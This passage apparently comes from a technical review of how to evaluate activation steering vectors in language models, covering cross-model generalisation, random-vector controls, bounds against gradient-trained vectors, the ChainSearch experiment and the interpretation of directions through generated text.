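| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46 |

The difference in means expressed the concept equally well in the new languages, but the loss of relevance more than doubled, which a test that measured only the concept would not have detected.

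Success in one model is also weak evidence of success in others. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by comparing a model's final prediction with a prediction read from an earlier layer. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. On TruthfulQA, DoLa clearly helped the original Llama 7B and Pythia but helped most of the others little or not at all. On one measure, it lowered the score of Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46.

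The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt, for tasks such as translating a word or giving its opposite. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is an activation taken from a prompt with examples, and the experimenter substitutes it for the activation in a prompt without them. The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations in which each method reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

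| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, tuned | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47 | 76 | 69 |
| At least 75% | 37 | 68 | 54 |
| At least 90% | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| At least 100% | 12 | 28 | 16 |

If success means reaching 90% of five-example accuracy, function vectors failed in 80% of combinations with default settings and in 48% after tuning, while task vectors failed in 65%. The tuned result is probably optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues searched eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer (2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers) and took the best score on 50 test words. Some settings would have done well by luck. The failure rates don't apply to differences in means, which the study didn't test, but they show how much a method's reputation can depend on a few models.

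A comparison should also report how many answers improved and how many got worse, since a vector that works on average can still push many answers the wrong way. Results also vary with the choice of training examples. Yang and colleagues measure this by extracting each vector five times, each time from a different sample of 24 examples, while keeping the strength and test prompts the same. If two methods differ by less than one method varies between samples, their ranking could easily change with new data.

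Finally, a comparison needs random vectors of the same length, because adding any large vector changes a model's output. In one test in *Genesis Steering* (2026), vectors computed from repeated random samples of the training data succeeded 92–95% of the time, while a random direction succeeded 1% of the time. Another control splits the training examples into two random groups and subtracts one group's average from the other's. The resulting vector is usually much shorter than one from correctly labelled examples, so the experimenter should scale it up to the same length before comparing the two.

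### Estimating the gap to the best vector

A vector can pass all these tests and still be far from the best available. To estimate the gap, the experimenter can train a vector v̂ directly on the objective. Let S(v) be the score of the vector in question and S(0) the score without steering. If v̂ is the best vector the search finds, then

v's share of the possible gain ≤ [S(v) − S(0)] / [S(v̂) − S(0)]

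If the score is 10 without steering, 68 with v and 90 with v̂, then v achieves at most 58/80, or 72.5%, of the possible gain. The true share could be lower, because a better vector than v̂ may exist. If v̂ scores no higher than v, the bound is uninformative, and the search for a better vector may have failed.

Gradient descent can get stuck in a local optimum, a vector that no small change would improve although a better one exists elsewhere. Starting the search from several random vectors helps. If each start has a 10% chance of reaching the best region, 20 independent starts will all miss it about 12% of the time, so agreement between the runs makes a much better vector less likely but can't rule it out. One run should also start from v, to check whether small changes can improve it.

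In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) used a trained vector as a control in this way. They built ChainSearch, a version of a number puzzle in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to write out each calculation and go back when it hit a dead end. Its final answer was correct 71% of the time. They wanted to know whether the model had a direction for being on the right track, and whether steering along it would make the model answer correctly more often.

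By the end of the reasoning, a probe had about a 94% chance of scoring a correct attempt above an incorrect one. The team then steered with probe weights, differences in means and gradient-trained vectors. If only the trained vectors had worked, the problem would have been how the other vectors were estimated. If none worked, adding a vector might be the wrong kind of intervention.

None of the directions worked consistently. In tests on attention heads with 256 new problems, the difference in means and the trained vector each corrected five answers at their best, but they also made four and three correct answers wrong, respectively. Steering with probe weights at all 22 available heads corrected three answers and made seven wrong. Choosing heads where the two classes were far apart worked no better than choosing heads at random, which fits Wang and Veitch's results on truthfulness. Steering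 before every calculation changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

For the trained vector, the net gain was two answers, or 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.4 to 2.9. This rules out a large benefit from that vector in that setting. It is weaker evidence that no vector would help, because the training loss never rewarded a vector for improving the search for a solution, which is where it could have helped most. Nwadike and colleagues kept the model's original reasoning fixed and trained the vector to make a correct final answer more likely after it, but in the test the model wrote new reasoning with the vector in place.

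They did check that training had settled, by requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 between vectors 20 steps apart, but a search stuck in a local optimum would also pass this check. In their experiment on steering strength, they tried each setting on only 16 validation problems. The model would normally get about five of these wrong, so they could easily have missed a useful strength. A stronger control would be to train the vector on a reward for correct answers, as Sinii and colleagues did, and to repeat the training from many starting points. The extra runs would take little compute because the model is so small.

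### Parts that predict something

A team that claims a vector has meaningful parts should find the same parts when it repeats the extraction with new examples or a new random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) suggests that SAE directions may not pass this test. Recurrence alone isn't enough, because directions can recur without being useful for steering. In ChainSearch, the directions at attention heads stayed similar from one step of a calculation to the next, but steering with them did not help.

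The parts should also predict the effects of combinations that the team hasn't tried. Suppose that four parts raise informality by 6, 4, 2 and 0 points when used alone. If their effects add up, the six possible pairs should raise it by 10, 8, 6, 6, 4 and 2 points. If every pair instead raises it by about 6, the average prediction is right, but the individual effects don't help us choose a pair. A prediction based on the parts should therefore be more accurate than one that gives every pair the same value. The labels need a similar test. A part called "warmth" should still change warmth more than grammar in new combinations.

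Chosen parts should also work better than the same number of random ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) kept the top half of the k highest-ranked SAE directions and replaced the rest with directions drawn at random from ranks between k/2 and 3k/2. Some of these partly random sets steered better than the original set, so the ranking had not found the best parts. By contrast, Arad and colleagues found that keeping only directions with a large effect on the output raised the number of concept-related words in the steered text, while keeping the same number at random brought no significant improvement.

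### Text that activates a direction

Another check is to find out what kind of text activates a direction, without using the examples from which it was extracted. The usual approach is to search a large collection of text, but the collection may not contain a good match. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write the text instead. They started from a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, inserted the direction v into its activations and rewarded it for text x with a high score

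s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the activation at token t when the original model reads the text. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model and measuring the cosine similarity.

They tested the method on difference-in-means vectors for 334 AxBench concepts and on BiPO vectors for 119 behaviours, although its training had included no steering vectors. A language model read eight pieces of text for each vector and chose the concept from ten options, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. These are the success rates (%):

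| What the judge read | Difference in means | BiPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text written to activate the vector | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| Descriptions from another trained model | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Closest matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Replies steered with the vector | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| New examples of the concept | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Text from the model before this training | 19.5 | 13.2 |

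The high score for BiPO vectors is some evidence that gradient-trained vectors have some connection with ordinary text. The BiPO vectors scored lower than averages, but the two sets covered different concepts, so the difference doesn't show that trained vectors are harder to interpret.

Having a judge choose from ten options can't show that a vector is free of confounds. If an informality vector also contains a party topic, the generated text may be slang about parties, and the judge will still choose "informal" if the other nine options are unrelated. Adding "parties" as an option, or asking the judge to describe the text without any options, would be a harder test. The method also shows what activates a direction, not what adding it does. The probes in AxBench and ChainSearch detected their targets well but steered poorly.

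A failure to find suitable text is not strong evidence against a direction either. De Schamphelaere and colleagues failed to activate about 11% of 512 SAE directions with eight attempts, and 6.5% with 64. Failures were much more common for directions related to lists and tables than for those related to topics. The generated examples also varied less than real ones, so they can make a direction look narrower than it is. Descriptions based on them matched only 38% of the new passages that activated a direction, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real text. The study tested only one model at one layer, so these rates may differ elsewhere.
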